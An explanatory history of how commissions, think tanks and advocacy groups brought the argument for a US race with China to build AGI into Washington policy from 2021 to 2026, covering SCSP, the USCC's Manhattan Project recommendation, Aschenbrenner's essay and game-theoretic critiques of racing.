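# How think tanks and commissions brought the AGI race with China to Washington

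## What was the AGI race argument, and which Washington institutions carried it?

The AGI race argument is the claim that the United States must build artificial general intelligence before China does, because whichever country has it first will gain a lead that the other may never close. People in San Francisco's AI companies had talked this way for years. Between 2021 and 2026, a fairly small set of commissions, think tanks, fellowships and advocacy groups did much to bring the idea into American national-security policy. Some of them pressed the argument on officials. Others took the technology just as seriously but advised against a race, or doubted that China was in one.

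### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Writers set different thresholds for it, and a lower threshold would be reached sooner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares AGI with the most competent humans. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had in mind models as smart as PhDs or experts that could work beside people as colleagues. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, described AGI as coming in levels and forecast the next level for that same year.

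Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. AGI would supposedly lead to it through a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and produce better systems, which then do the research faster. The runaway version of this loop is called an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably visible already in the work that coding agents do for AI developers. In 2026 the Trump White House also began calling AI in general "superintelligence", as Liu and Widder (2026) point out in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, so an official who uses the term may not mean AI that far surpasses people.

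A first-mover advantage is whatever a state gains by reaching AGI before its rivals, and it could be brief. A decisive strategic advantage is a much stronger idea, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals permanently. The standard definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, refers to "complete world domination". People who talk loosely about the race often shift from the first idea to the second.

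Export controls, the main instrument of American policy here, restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China and other countries. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of these chips, so a government that can cut off the supply can hope to slow a rival down. Customers can also use chips over a network without importing them, so the rules have had to change with the technology. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on the ChinaTechNews site.

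### The four claims

Taken apart, the race argument is a chain:

1. AGI may arrive within years.
2. The first state to have it gains a lasting advantage.
3. China's government is trying to be first.
4. The United States should therefore speed up its own development, or hold China back, ahead of other goals.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the view in much the same way, but also spells out the premise that a nation's security depends on who gains the decisive advantage. It also explains why the argument depends so heavily on that advantage being lasting. A race needs a finish line. Nobody speaks of a GDP race, because a country that falls behind in GDP can catch up. If the same were true of AGI, losing would be unpleasant but survivable.

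Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing to a finish line as a prisoner's dilemma, though they dispute the payoffs. In their example, two states each score 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone scores 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Only the order of the numbers matters. Racing scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races, so each state races whatever it expects of the other. Both finish with 2 when they could have had 3. Against this, they argue that a hurried project raises the danger of war and of losing control of the AI, which would harm the winner too, and that one state's decision to race makes the other's more likely. They concede that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but deny that anyone has such an opponent.

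Rendall and colleagues accept that AGI may be close but reject nearly everything else in the race argument. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts gave even odds that machines would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and add that many now expect AGI within a decade and a few think it has already arrived. Yet they advise the United States to put safety and cooperation first. They report the view that espionage could make any lead short-lived, and they think China is not yet intent on racing to superintelligence.

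*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history published by Transformer, whose main funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving, describes Trump officials who dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent but still wanted to beat China. They saw the contest as one over diffusion, the spread of AI through an economy or across the world. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant a world running on American technology. Someone who holds this view has little reason to fund a crash programme for AGI and some reason to sell China chips.

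"Hawk" and "dove" are poor labels for the institutions in this history. Readers can learn more about each one by considering separately what its people said about when AGI would arrive, what advantage it would bring, what China intended, and what should be done.

### Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

The best-known statement of the whole argument came from outside Washington. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a 165-page essay published online in June 2024, started with trends in computing and ended with the fate of democracy. OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner two months earlier, officially for leaking internal information. According to Fortune (2025), he describes the leak as a routine request for comments on a document, and blames his dismissal on a memo in which he had called the company's defences against foreign theft badly inadequate.

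The case for AGI soon is an extrapolation from recent progress. The computing power used to train leading models was slightly more than tripling each year, and better algorithms were adding about as much again, for a combined factor of ten a year, or ten thousand over four years. Aschenbrenner also counted what he called "unhobbling", the changes that turn a chatbot into an agent that can carry out work. He estimated that the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler. A second jump of that size by 2027 would make AGI "strikingly plausible". After that, hundreds of millions of AGI systems might do AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

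In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the military advantage that superintelligence could bring. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with weapons some twenty or thirty years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough in a fast intelligence explosion. He thought such a lead would probably defeat even a nuclear deterrent, since better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage launchers.

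This is the most speculative part of the essay. The Gulf War is evidence about a gap in weapons that armies had already built and practised with. To turn a year's lead in software into a similar gap, a country would have to design, test and manufacture weapons at unprecedented speed. Sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite make this point about procurement and production. Aschenbrenner acknowledged such obstacles but argued that a billion superintelligent scientists would make a lot of progress despite them. He may be right, but he was judging machines that did not exist when he wrote.

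He was more guarded about China than his reputation suggests. He forecast a Chinese effort to build AGI but did not report that one was under way, writing of what would follow "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI." He thought China could outbuild the United States and steal the algorithms. China could already make good enough chips, though at higher cost, and in a decade it had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He thought security at the American labs was so poor that infiltrating them would be trivial.

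He wanted the democracies to hold a "healthy lead" of perhaps two years, partly for safety. A country two years ahead could give up six months to check whether its systems were under control, while a country only two months ahead could not risk the pause. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because each side could break out in secret and would gain too much by doing so. A bargain with China would come later, once China could see that it had lost. In *The Project* he predicted an AGI effort under American government direction by 2027 or 2028, perhaps organised much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He insisted that this was mainly a description of what would happen, but he also called it the only sane option, so it could reasonably be read as a recommendation. In the closing chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, he named his position "AGI realism" and set it against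 both those who wanted an indefinite pause and those who dismissed the dangers.

An AI governance expert told Fortune that Aschenbrenner's essay put what was already common wisdom inside the AI labs into a form that outsiders could follow. Policymakers and national-security officials passed it around. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a plan for securing a large government AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, says the proposal for such a programme "hit the mainstream" when the essay was published. Aschenbrenner also started a hedge fund that bets on AI and managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. The fund gives him a financial interest in being believed, though his friends see it as proof that he believes what he wrote.

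### Five kinds of institution

An essayist can persuade officials but has no formal role in their work. The institutions that took up these ideas either had such a role or knew how to get one, and they gained it in different ways.

A congressional commission has the most official standing, because Congress creates it, funds it and tells it what to study. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000. Its mandate, restated alongside its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), is to report each year on how trade and economic ties with China affect American security, and to recommend action by Congress or the executive. Its recommendations are not binding, so the government did not have to act when the commission called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by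 former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, was a temporary body of the same type.

Think tanks have no mandate. They get their money from foundations, companies, governments and private donors, and they gain access by being useful. Their staff write reports, testify in Congress, brief officials and quite often become officials. *Superpowers and AGI*, a typical think tank paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), offers a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI develops.

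A private organisation, usually a non-profit, runs a federally funded research centre for a government agency under a long-term contract. The centre may not compete with ordinary firms for government work, and in return its researchers can see sensitive data that outside contractors normally can't. RAND, founded to advise the Air Force after the Second World War, operates several such centres. It also accepts private grants, including some from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, so readers cannot tell from RAND's name alone who paid for a given paper on AGI.

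The Horizon Fellowship, a policy fellowship that Open Philanthropy also funded, placed people with AI expertise in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fellows can work alongside the staff who draft bills and memos, which few people who write reports get to do. Their arguments are much harder to trace than published recommendations.

Advocacy groups openly try to change laws and votes. They lobby, buy advertisements and organise supporters, with money from donors or industry. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about an AI race with China in 2025. Groups worried about AI safety use similar methods for other ends. Companies also argue in their own name. Anthropic, for example, argues that democracies must lead in AI.

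Some people worked across these categories. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces the key work on the 2022 export controls to several people who had overlapped at the White House science office and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that received Open Philanthropy money. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at Schmidt's commission.

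### Timeline, 2017 to 2026

Transformer's history supplies several of the earlier dates.

- **2017:** China's State Council publishes its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aims to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030.
- **2021:** Schmidt's commission warns that the United States is not sufficiently prepared, and calls for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment.
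- **October 2022:** The Biden administration restricts China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. OpenAI releases ChatGPT the following month.
- **June 2024:** Aschenbrenner publishes "Situational Awareness".
- **November 2024:** The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommends its Manhattan Project-like programme.
- **January 2025:** Donald Trump revokes Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model the same day.
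- **July 2025:** The White House issues an AI Action Plan that describes the country as in a race for "global dominance" in AI.
- **March 2026:** China's 15th Five-Year Plan includes a cautious line about exploring paths to general AI. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, sees Chinese developers as racing along other axes of progress.
- **September 2026:** Trump proclaims "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and, later in the month, receives Xi Jinping in Washington.
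- **November 2026:** The review commission sends Congress 30 new recommendations on 18 November, as Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi are due to meet again that week at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, with AI among the expected subjects.

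## How did Eric Schmidt's commission and its successor come to call for an AGI moonshot?

The people around Eric Schmidt spent six years making the case for AI before they asked a president for a crash programme to acquire AGI. Rivalry with China was part of that case from the start, and AGI fitted easily into it when they added it later.

### From commission to think tank

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. Schmidt had been chairing the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon on adopting commercial technology. Mac Thornberry, then chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, called him about the new commission, according to AI Today's *AI for National Prosperity* (2025), a magazine promoting an expo that the commission's team now runs. The other commissioners included Safra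 Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon's cloud business and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, so companies that sell computing to the government were well represented. Ylli Bajraktari, a former chief of staff to Trump's national security adviser H. R. McMaster, ran the staff.

The commission's task was to tell the president and Congress how to advance AI, machine learning and related technologies for national security and defence. SCSP, its successor, quotes that mandate in an account of its own origins, and the wording does not mention AGI. In the 756-page final report, published in March 2021, the commissioners called for the country to spend whatever it took to keep its lead in innovation, as well as for the larger Pentagon budget and the tighter controls on chip-making equipment. China was a large part of the reason. The team later wrote that it had begun with the convictions that AI would change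 the distribution of power and that technology had become the main battleground between the United States and China. Bajraktari told the magazine that "if we lose here, we will lose on everything."

In a statement to the Senate, Bajraktari said that Congress had enacted many of the commission's legislative recommendations. He is not a neutral source, but few temporary commissions see many of their recommendations become law.

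The commission's mandate ran out in October 2021. According to AI Today, Henry Kissinger proposed to Schmidt that they revive the model of the Special Studies Project for AI and the threat from China. Kissinger had led that project in the 1950s as a private effort under the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, and it produced reports on foreign policy and defence. Schmidt took his team with him to the new body, which he called the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). Unlike the commission, SCSP is a private non-profit that sets its own agenda. Schmidt chairs it, and Thornberry joined its board of advisers.

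### AGI enters the vocabulary

By May 2024 AGI had its own section in SCSP's main strategy document, *Vision for Competitiveness* (2024). The team modelled the document on NSC-68, the secret 1950 paper that set out the American strategy of containing the Soviet Union. They also quoted Dean Acheson, the secretary of state at the time, who said the purpose of NSC-68 was to "so bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" that a president could make a decision and see it carried out. *Vision for Competitiveness* is the same kind of brief, and it calls China, Russia, Iran and North Korea an "Axis of Disruptors" and describes success between 2025 and 2030 as critical.

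The team was more tentative about AGI itself. They wrote that its definition was still changing and that there might be no single breakthrough to mark its arrival. They expected progress to come through AI agents that had longer memories and could use tools and carry out plans. Citing an essay by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, they described the threshold as general ability at virtually all tasks, based on knowledge exceeding that of all humanity. This is a much higher threshold than matching people at most cognitive tasks.

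SCSP left the timing open, writing "if some form of AGI is approaching", but it was much surer about America's rivals. It said other nations would "undoubtedly strive to be the first to achieve it", and argued that discussion of AGI must not dwell mainly on its risks because America's competitors wanted the technological lead. SCSP had thus already made most of the race argument in a loose form.

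The proposal was correspondingly modest. A task force drawn from government, industry, universities and civil society would write a national AGI strategy. Its members would study what AGI required and how far rivals had got, prepare workers and schools for the effects, draft rules against misuse, and coordinate with allies. Kissinger and Schmidt had suggested a similar commission on AI in a 2021 book. SCSP's press release, *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases A Vision for Competitiveness*, listed AGI first among six technologies that deserved national "moonshot" programmes. But at this point the team described specific projects only for the other five, including fusion plants connected to the grid, 500 advanced factories and a standing defence against pathogens.

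This was a month before Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", so Schmidt's team cannot have taken the race argument from that essay. Aschenbrenner could have taken it from them, but a common source seems likelier, because SCSP went to Altman for its idea of AGI and Aschenbrenner had worked at Altman's company until that spring.

The essay may still have affected what came next. On 30 September 2024, five weeks before the presidential election, Foreign Policy published Bajraktari's article "The Artificial General Intelligence Presidency is Coming". As the title suggests, AGI had become an issue to raise with the next president. By January SCSP had dropped the "if" and wanted several Manhattan Project-style programmes at once. In those eight months, people in Washington had read Aschenbrenner, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had made its own recommendation,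 and Altman had published new forecasts. Any of these could explain the change of tone, and probably more than one contributed.

### The memo to the incoming president

SCSP wrote a series of memos for Donald Trump's transition team. Bajraktari's cover letter, *Seizing the Tech Future*, listed the questions that the new administration would face, beginning with whether the country was organised and prepared for AGI. The team gave its answer in SCSP's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, a six-page paper on how to win "the AGI competition with China". Bajraktari and PJ Maykish, a senior adviser at SCSP, discussed the paper on SCSP's podcast ten days before the inauguration, in *AGI with PJ Maykish* (2025).

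They compared America and China on current AI technology, national ambition and infrastructure, and concluded that America had better models but China's effort was better organised.

The first comparison favoured the United States. Private investment in AI in 2023 was almost nine times higher there than in China, and American founders started 897 new AI companies. But China's DeepSeek had just released V3, a model that reportedly outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o. The investment figure is also less impressive than it looks, because it excludes government spending. Elsewhere in the memo, Special Competitive Studies Project staff cited estimates that Beijing had pledged well over $100 billion to its chip industry since the mid-2010s, at least double what Washington had committed.

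The infrastructure comparison was mixed. The United States had half of the world's largest data centres, and three American companies held over 60% of the cloud market. China generated more electricity, about 8,950 terawatt-hours in 2022 against 4,439 in the United States, which the memo treated as a greater capacity for sustained computing. But a national total includes the power used by households and steel mills, and China has more than four times as many people. AI depends more on how much new power a country can deliver to data centres and how quickly. China does well on that measure too, and Aschenbrenner had used it. The memo also cited China's more than three million 5G base stations, which are even weaker evidence because they help people use AI but contribute little to training it.

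Timing is also a problem for the case for alarm, because the authors expected the "next level" of AGI within the year. On that schedule, existing models, chips and data centres, which were mostly American strengths, would matter far more than power stations or patents. The case therefore depended heavily on the remaining comparison, which was of ambition.

### Do two Beijing institutes amount to a national drive?

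According to the Special Competitive Studies Project, China had "at least two national programs with the open ambition to achieve AGI." One was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which does fundamental research and trains researchers. The other was the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which draws on cognitive science and neuroscience. The United States had no government programme with AGI in its name. The project thought the most ambitious federal effort might be a $2 billion campaign that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had announced in 2018.

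This is thin evidence for a national drive. The paper takes its descriptions of the two institutes from their own websites and gives no budget, headcount or computing capacity for either, so a reader cannot tell whether they are respectable laboratories or the start of a Chinese Manhattan Project. It also cites the 2017 development plan to show that Xi Jinping wanted China to lead the world in AI by 2030, but that goal covers AI as a whole and could be met without AGI.

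The comparison is also lopsided, because the memo counts Chinese organisations that give AGI as their aim but only government programmes in the United States. Yet OpenAI's declared purpose is to build AGI, and according to the memo, a handful of American companies, including OpenAI, had produced most of the world's foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other AI products are built). The United States comes out well ahead if one counts everyone openly trying to build AGI in both countries and compares their resources.

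If the institutes are state programmes, as the authors called them, then Chinese officials are willing to support AGI research under that name, and American intelligence agencies have good reason to follow it. But supporting this research is much less than making it a national priority to reach AGI first.

### What the memo asked for

The authors mainly asked for a set of parallel "moonshot" programmes to acquire AGI platforms and applications for national security. They reasoned that because AGI was not purely a matter of hardware, the government could afford to back several approaches at once and improve its odds that one would succeed. They did not say how much this would cost.

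One programme would build a computing cluster for AGI on a military base in the Washington region, where officials would have ready access to the systems. The army's engineers and quicker permits would speed construction. A general would lead the programme under the president's AI czar, much as a general had helped run Operation Warp Speed, the effort to produce Covid-19 vaccines. For the first six months a steering committee would report directly to the president, modelled on the 1940 committee of scientists whose work led to radar and the atomic bomb. Longer-term money would come partly from a national infrastructure bank, which could lend, guarantee loans and take stakes in large projects.

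In the memo's most aggressive proposal, the Special Competitive Studies Project wanted the National Security Council to prepare options for the president to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" other countries' AGI systems that were "weaponized against the United States". Its examples, taken from the commission's 2021 report, were platforms for biological weapons, autonomous cyberattack and propaganda. Read literally, the proposal does not permit an attack on a rival's laboratory merely because the laboratory is ahead. But "weaponized" can be interpreted broadly when applied to a general-purpose technology, and the project did not say who would decide when a system had been weaponized.

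International cooperation got much less space. One item called for shared information, joint research, and norms and standards to reduce global risks. Another listed cooperation with export controls and technology denial as ways to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Neither item named any partners. The six pages contain no proposal for talks with Beijing and no plan for keeping AGI under human control. They mention "safe and controllable AGI" only in describing one of the Beijing institutes.

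The memo also doesn't explain how reaching AGI first would give the United States a lasting lead. SCSP presented AGI as the next general-purpose technology after electrification and digitisation. Those technologies spread to every industrial economy, and the countries that adopted them late could still grow rich. Yet the memo closes by promising that decisive action could secure American "dominance for the next century." Aschenbrenner had at least tried to show how a short lead might become a lasting one, through an intelligence explosion and the weapons that would follow. Someone who accepted SCSP's comparison with electricity could reasonably conclude that Washington should concentrate on getting AI into wide use and worry less about who reached AGI first.

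### SCSP after the memo

Two months later, as Fortune (2025) reported, Schmidt himself co-wrote a paper against a Manhattan Project-style push for AGI.

SCSP aimed much of its work in 2025 at a wider public. It held an AI expo in Washington in June, ran workshops at universities, and made an online course for mid-level managers in national-security agencies. Ryan Carpenter, who leads the workshops, told AI Today that students had often never heard "that our country needs you to win this techno-economic competition". This outreach may have a more lasting influence than a memo, though its influence is harder to measure. It does not depend on any view about AGI.

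In October 2025 SCSP announced a task force on AI and the future of work with Nvidia, the chip designer, and planned a final report for October 2026. In March SCSP (2026) named the co-chairs as Bajraktari, Nvidia co-founder Chris Malachowsky, and Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat. Bajraktari had previously thanked Rounds and other senators for acting on the old commission's proposals. Nvidia has a commercial interest in how Washington understands the contest with China, because export controls restrict what the company can sell there. The AGI memo had called for strict controls.

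The task force deals with skills, education and jobs. SCSP's *AI & the Future of Work*, the project's report page, presents a workforce able to use AI as a condition of American leadership. In 2024 preparing workers had been one part of the proposed AGI strategy. Now it was a large project of its own, framed around AI rather than AGI. SCSP no longer gave AGI the prominence it had in the transition memos, but competition with China remained prominent. In an undated profile, *Ylli Bajraktari Has a New Vision for U.S. Competitiveness*, Bajraktari argues that the contest with China over who writes this century's rules will be settled within five years, which could be true whether or not anyone builds AGI in that time.

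## Why did a congressional commission ask for a Manhattan Project for AGI?

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, put a race to AGI first on its list of recommendations. SCSP made a similar recommendation in its memo to the incoming president some weeks later. The commissioners who defended the idea argued that the first country to have AGI could shift the balance of power, and that Washington should not wait for proof that China was ahead. The commission published almost no evidence that China was trying to build AGI.

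### The commission and its advice

The party leaders in the House and Senate each choose three of the twelve commissioners, who serve two-year terms. The commissioners focus on trade and security rather than computing, and they have a reputation for taking a hard line on China, according to the trade bulletin *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*.

A recommendation matters only if a member of Congress writes it into a bill or an official takes it up. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) says that Congress adopted many of the commission's 2017 proposals on screening foreign investment in a 2018 law.

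The commissioners held six public hearings, heard 59 witnesses and received classified briefings for the 2024 report. All twelve voted for it, according to the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), and they placed the AGI proposal among the ten recommendations they considered most significant. The proposal therefore had the formal backing of appointees from both parties. But the commissioners voted on 32 recommendations as a package, so the unanimous vote doesn't show how strongly each of them supported this one.

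### The recommendation

The commissioners asked Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. They named two specific steps:

- Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, with funding attached, for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies "and others". The work would go ahead at a pace and scale that matched the goal of American leadership in AGI.
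- Congress would direct the defence secretary to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", so that the project had national priority.

The contracts would run for several years because Congress normally provides money a year at a time, and few companies would build a large data centre on a one-year promise. The DX rating is the higher of two priority ratings in the system the Pentagon uses to get its orders filled first. A supplier that can't fill all its orders on time must fill DX-rated ones before lower-rated and ordinary commercial ones. The rating doesn't provide any money, although MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, described it as giving AI programmes top funding and resources. It could still be a considerable power for AI, because a chipmaker or an electrical transformer manufacturer might have to make its other customers wait. The commissioners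 did not say which items they had in mind.

The commission also defined AGI loosely, as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." The second standard is close to superintelligence, and a machine could meet the first without meeting it. Congress could not have used this definition to tell when the programme had succeeded.

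The commissioners set no budget, deadline or lead agency. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, told Axios in early 2025 that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had also relied on contracts with industry. The Manhattan Project did use contractors, but the government owned the main plants and the bombs, and the army ran the project in secret. The commission left open whether the government would own the AGI or be the first customer of a company that owned it.

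### What the commissioners knew about China

In Tong's Reuters story, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, commissioner Jacob Helberg made the plainest claim about China's intentions: "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large defence contracts, added that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

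The USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the annual report's chapter covering AI, develops this second point. It argues that a lead in key technologies, especially those with first-mover advantages, would bring power and economic benefits far into the century. The commissioners had prepared for the chapter with a hearing in February 2024, which Helberg helped to open (transcript in USCC, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, 2024).

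But the chapter's key findings on AI do not mention AGI. The commissioners found that China was making rapid progress in AI and investing heavily, with military uses in mind such as autonomous drones and faster decision-making. They judged that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and that each country had some advantages in data. They also reported "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts" in China to develop advanced models. These findings are good evidence that China wanted to be strong in AI, but they don't show whether anyone in Beijing had decided to build AGI.

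Kuiken defended the proposal on different grounds. He said he had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on intelligence agencies to warn them. This is an argument for insurance, so it doesn't depend on evidence of a Chinese AGI programme. It is partly reasonable, since intelligence agencies do miss things. But it applies equally to any technology that a rival might be developing in secret, so it doesn't explain why AGI deserved a Manhattan Project. It also doesn't account for the possibility that an American crash programme would prompt China to start one.

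DeepSeek had released R1 by the time Kuiken spoke to Axios, and his interviewer asked whether the release had made the matter more urgent. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, thought the news came at a helpful time because the new administration was considering tighter export controls. He said American complacency "as China surged ahead" would worry him.

### Lovely's criticism

The freelance journalist Garrison Lovely published *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* in Obsolete on the same day the commission's report came out. He had searched the report's 793 pages for support for Helberg's claim and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. The commissioners may have heard evidence of a Chinese drive to build AGI from witnesses or in classified briefings, but they had not made that case to the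 public. Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment.

Lovely also found mistakes that suggested nobody with a technical background had checked the draft. The draft referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". He compared the affair to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defence officials warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

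One reader objected that a confused product name has no bearing on whether AGI would matter, and that the 2017 Chinese plan Lovely had cited was a poor guide to Beijing's private intentions seven years later. Lovely conceded that the plan was not the best evidence. He had never claimed to show that China was not racing, but he thought it telling that a commission with this subject and these resources had found nothing to cite. His point is fair but weaker than it looks. The commissioners may not have searched very hard, since their key findings cover batteries, biotechnology and quantum computing as well as AI. The missing evidence is a strong reason to doubt the recommendation, but only a weak reason to doubt that China was interested in AGI.

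The commissioners had also left AI safety out of their recommendations. They wanted an investigation into whether safety certificates for Chinese consumer products and medical devices were reliable, but they proposed no tests for the AGI that the government was to acquire. When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control of such a system, he said he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He acknowledged that there were risks and said the country would have to confront them along the way. His answer was about which government should have AGI, but the worry about losing control is that neither government would be in charge of it.

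### The case for and against a national project

A better case for government involvement starts with security. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, the consultancy Gladstone AI shares Aschenbrenner's worry about Chinese theft from American AI companies and also warns of sabotage. If Chinese spies copy a superintelligent system that an American company has trained, the United States will have paid to develop China's system as well as its own. A government can vet staff, share intelligence and protect buildings in ways that a private firm can't, and designing a data centre to resist spies is much cheaper than rebuilding it later. Gladstone also calls for reliable ways to control the AI and checks on the people who would command it. The commission asked for none of these protections. By Gladstone's reasoning, a fast project without them could leave the country worse off than no project.

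Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against the race itself in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, but argue that this belief, which makes the race seem necessary, also makes it extremely dangerous. Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they expect a race to raise the danger of war and of losing control of the AI. A rival that expected to be permanently dominated would have a strong reason to attack before the system was ready. Even if the developers kept control, the people in charge of the project would hold power that courts, elections and legislatures might be unable to check.

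In the prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum used, a state scored 4 by racing alone and 3 if both states held back. Suppose the dangers of winning reduce the 4 to 2.5. A state that expects its rival to hold back now prefers to hold back too, because 3 is better than 2.5. If it expects the rival to race, it will still race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Both states prefer that neither races, but each will hold back only if it is confident that the other will.

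Much then depends on whether the two governments could check on each other. If Aschenbrenner was right that the temptation to break out in secret would be too strong, the payoff from racing alone returns to near 4 and the trap disappears. The trap would also disappear if AGI didn't bring a decisive advantage, but so would most of the reason for a Manhattan Project.

### From AGI to quantum computers, chips and data

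Axios reported in early 2025 that members of Congress were mostly busy with budget legislation, though it expected work on specific bills to pick up. No bill to create the AGI programme appears to have followed. Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, and its purpose was to use AI in scientific research.

By then the commission had also moved on. None of the six hearings listed in the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) was specifically about AI, and the AGI programme does not appear in the public text of that year's 28 recommendations. This evidence is incomplete, because the commissioners classified the eighth recommendation and disclosed only that it concerned competition with China in advanced technology. They did not explain why the programme, their first priority the previous year, was missing. Helberg had left by then, and The Star's *Anthropic,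 China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep the AI lead* (2026) later described him as the architect of Pax Silica, the State Department's initiative on technology supply chains. But his departure can't be the whole explanation, because Kuiken, who came up with the programme, stayed on and had become vice chair by November 2026.

The commission applied the reasoning behind its AGI proposal to quantum computing in 2025. It asked Congress to adopt a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, with quantum computers that outperform ordinary ones in code-breaking, drug discovery and materials science. The commissioners wrote that being first could have "irreversible strategic consequences". They said that for this recommendation they presumed China was racing to build a machine able to break today's encryption and was probably hiding its best work.

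This was more candid than the AGI proposal, since readers could see that the Chinese race was an assumption. The goal was also clearer, because a computer either can or can't break a given code. The first country with a computer that could break its rivals' codes would be able to read much of their secret traffic. But "irreversible" is a strong word for an advantage that shrinks as governments and companies adopt encryption that quantum computers can't break. The same recommendation would have paid for such encryption.

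In 2025, the commissioners' work on AI focused on chips and robots. They wanted to replace sales of advanced chips with a "rent" model, under which customers in China could use chips above a certain power only through the cloud. Cloud providers would have to identify these customers and report suspicious behaviour. The Commerce Department would have to require tracking technology in controlled chips.

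The USCC research paper *Two Loops*, published in March 2026, moved further from AGI. It repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a glossary, but its argument is about factories. Chinese companies release open models, which others can download and run themselves, and these reduce the computing power needed to put AI to work. Chinese manufacturers that make wide use of them collect industrial data that American firms don't have. A Manhattan Project for AGI would do little to stop China from building an advantage this way, which the paper warns could happen even if export controls limited the training of China's largest models.

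The 2026 report followed in November with 30 recommendations, and open models were among its main concerns. According to Radio Free Asia, the commissioners proposed requiring independent security assessments and time-limited permits before anyone in the United States could use Chinese open models for critical infrastructure, national security or sensitive personal data. Companies selling advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales did not take manufacturing capacity that American customers needed, including for high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. The commissioners also wanted a national data initiative and a ban on transferring sensitive personal data to people under Chinese jurisdiction, even with the consent of the person concerned. Radio Free Asia's summary includes no AGI programme, but it does not cover all 30 recommendations.

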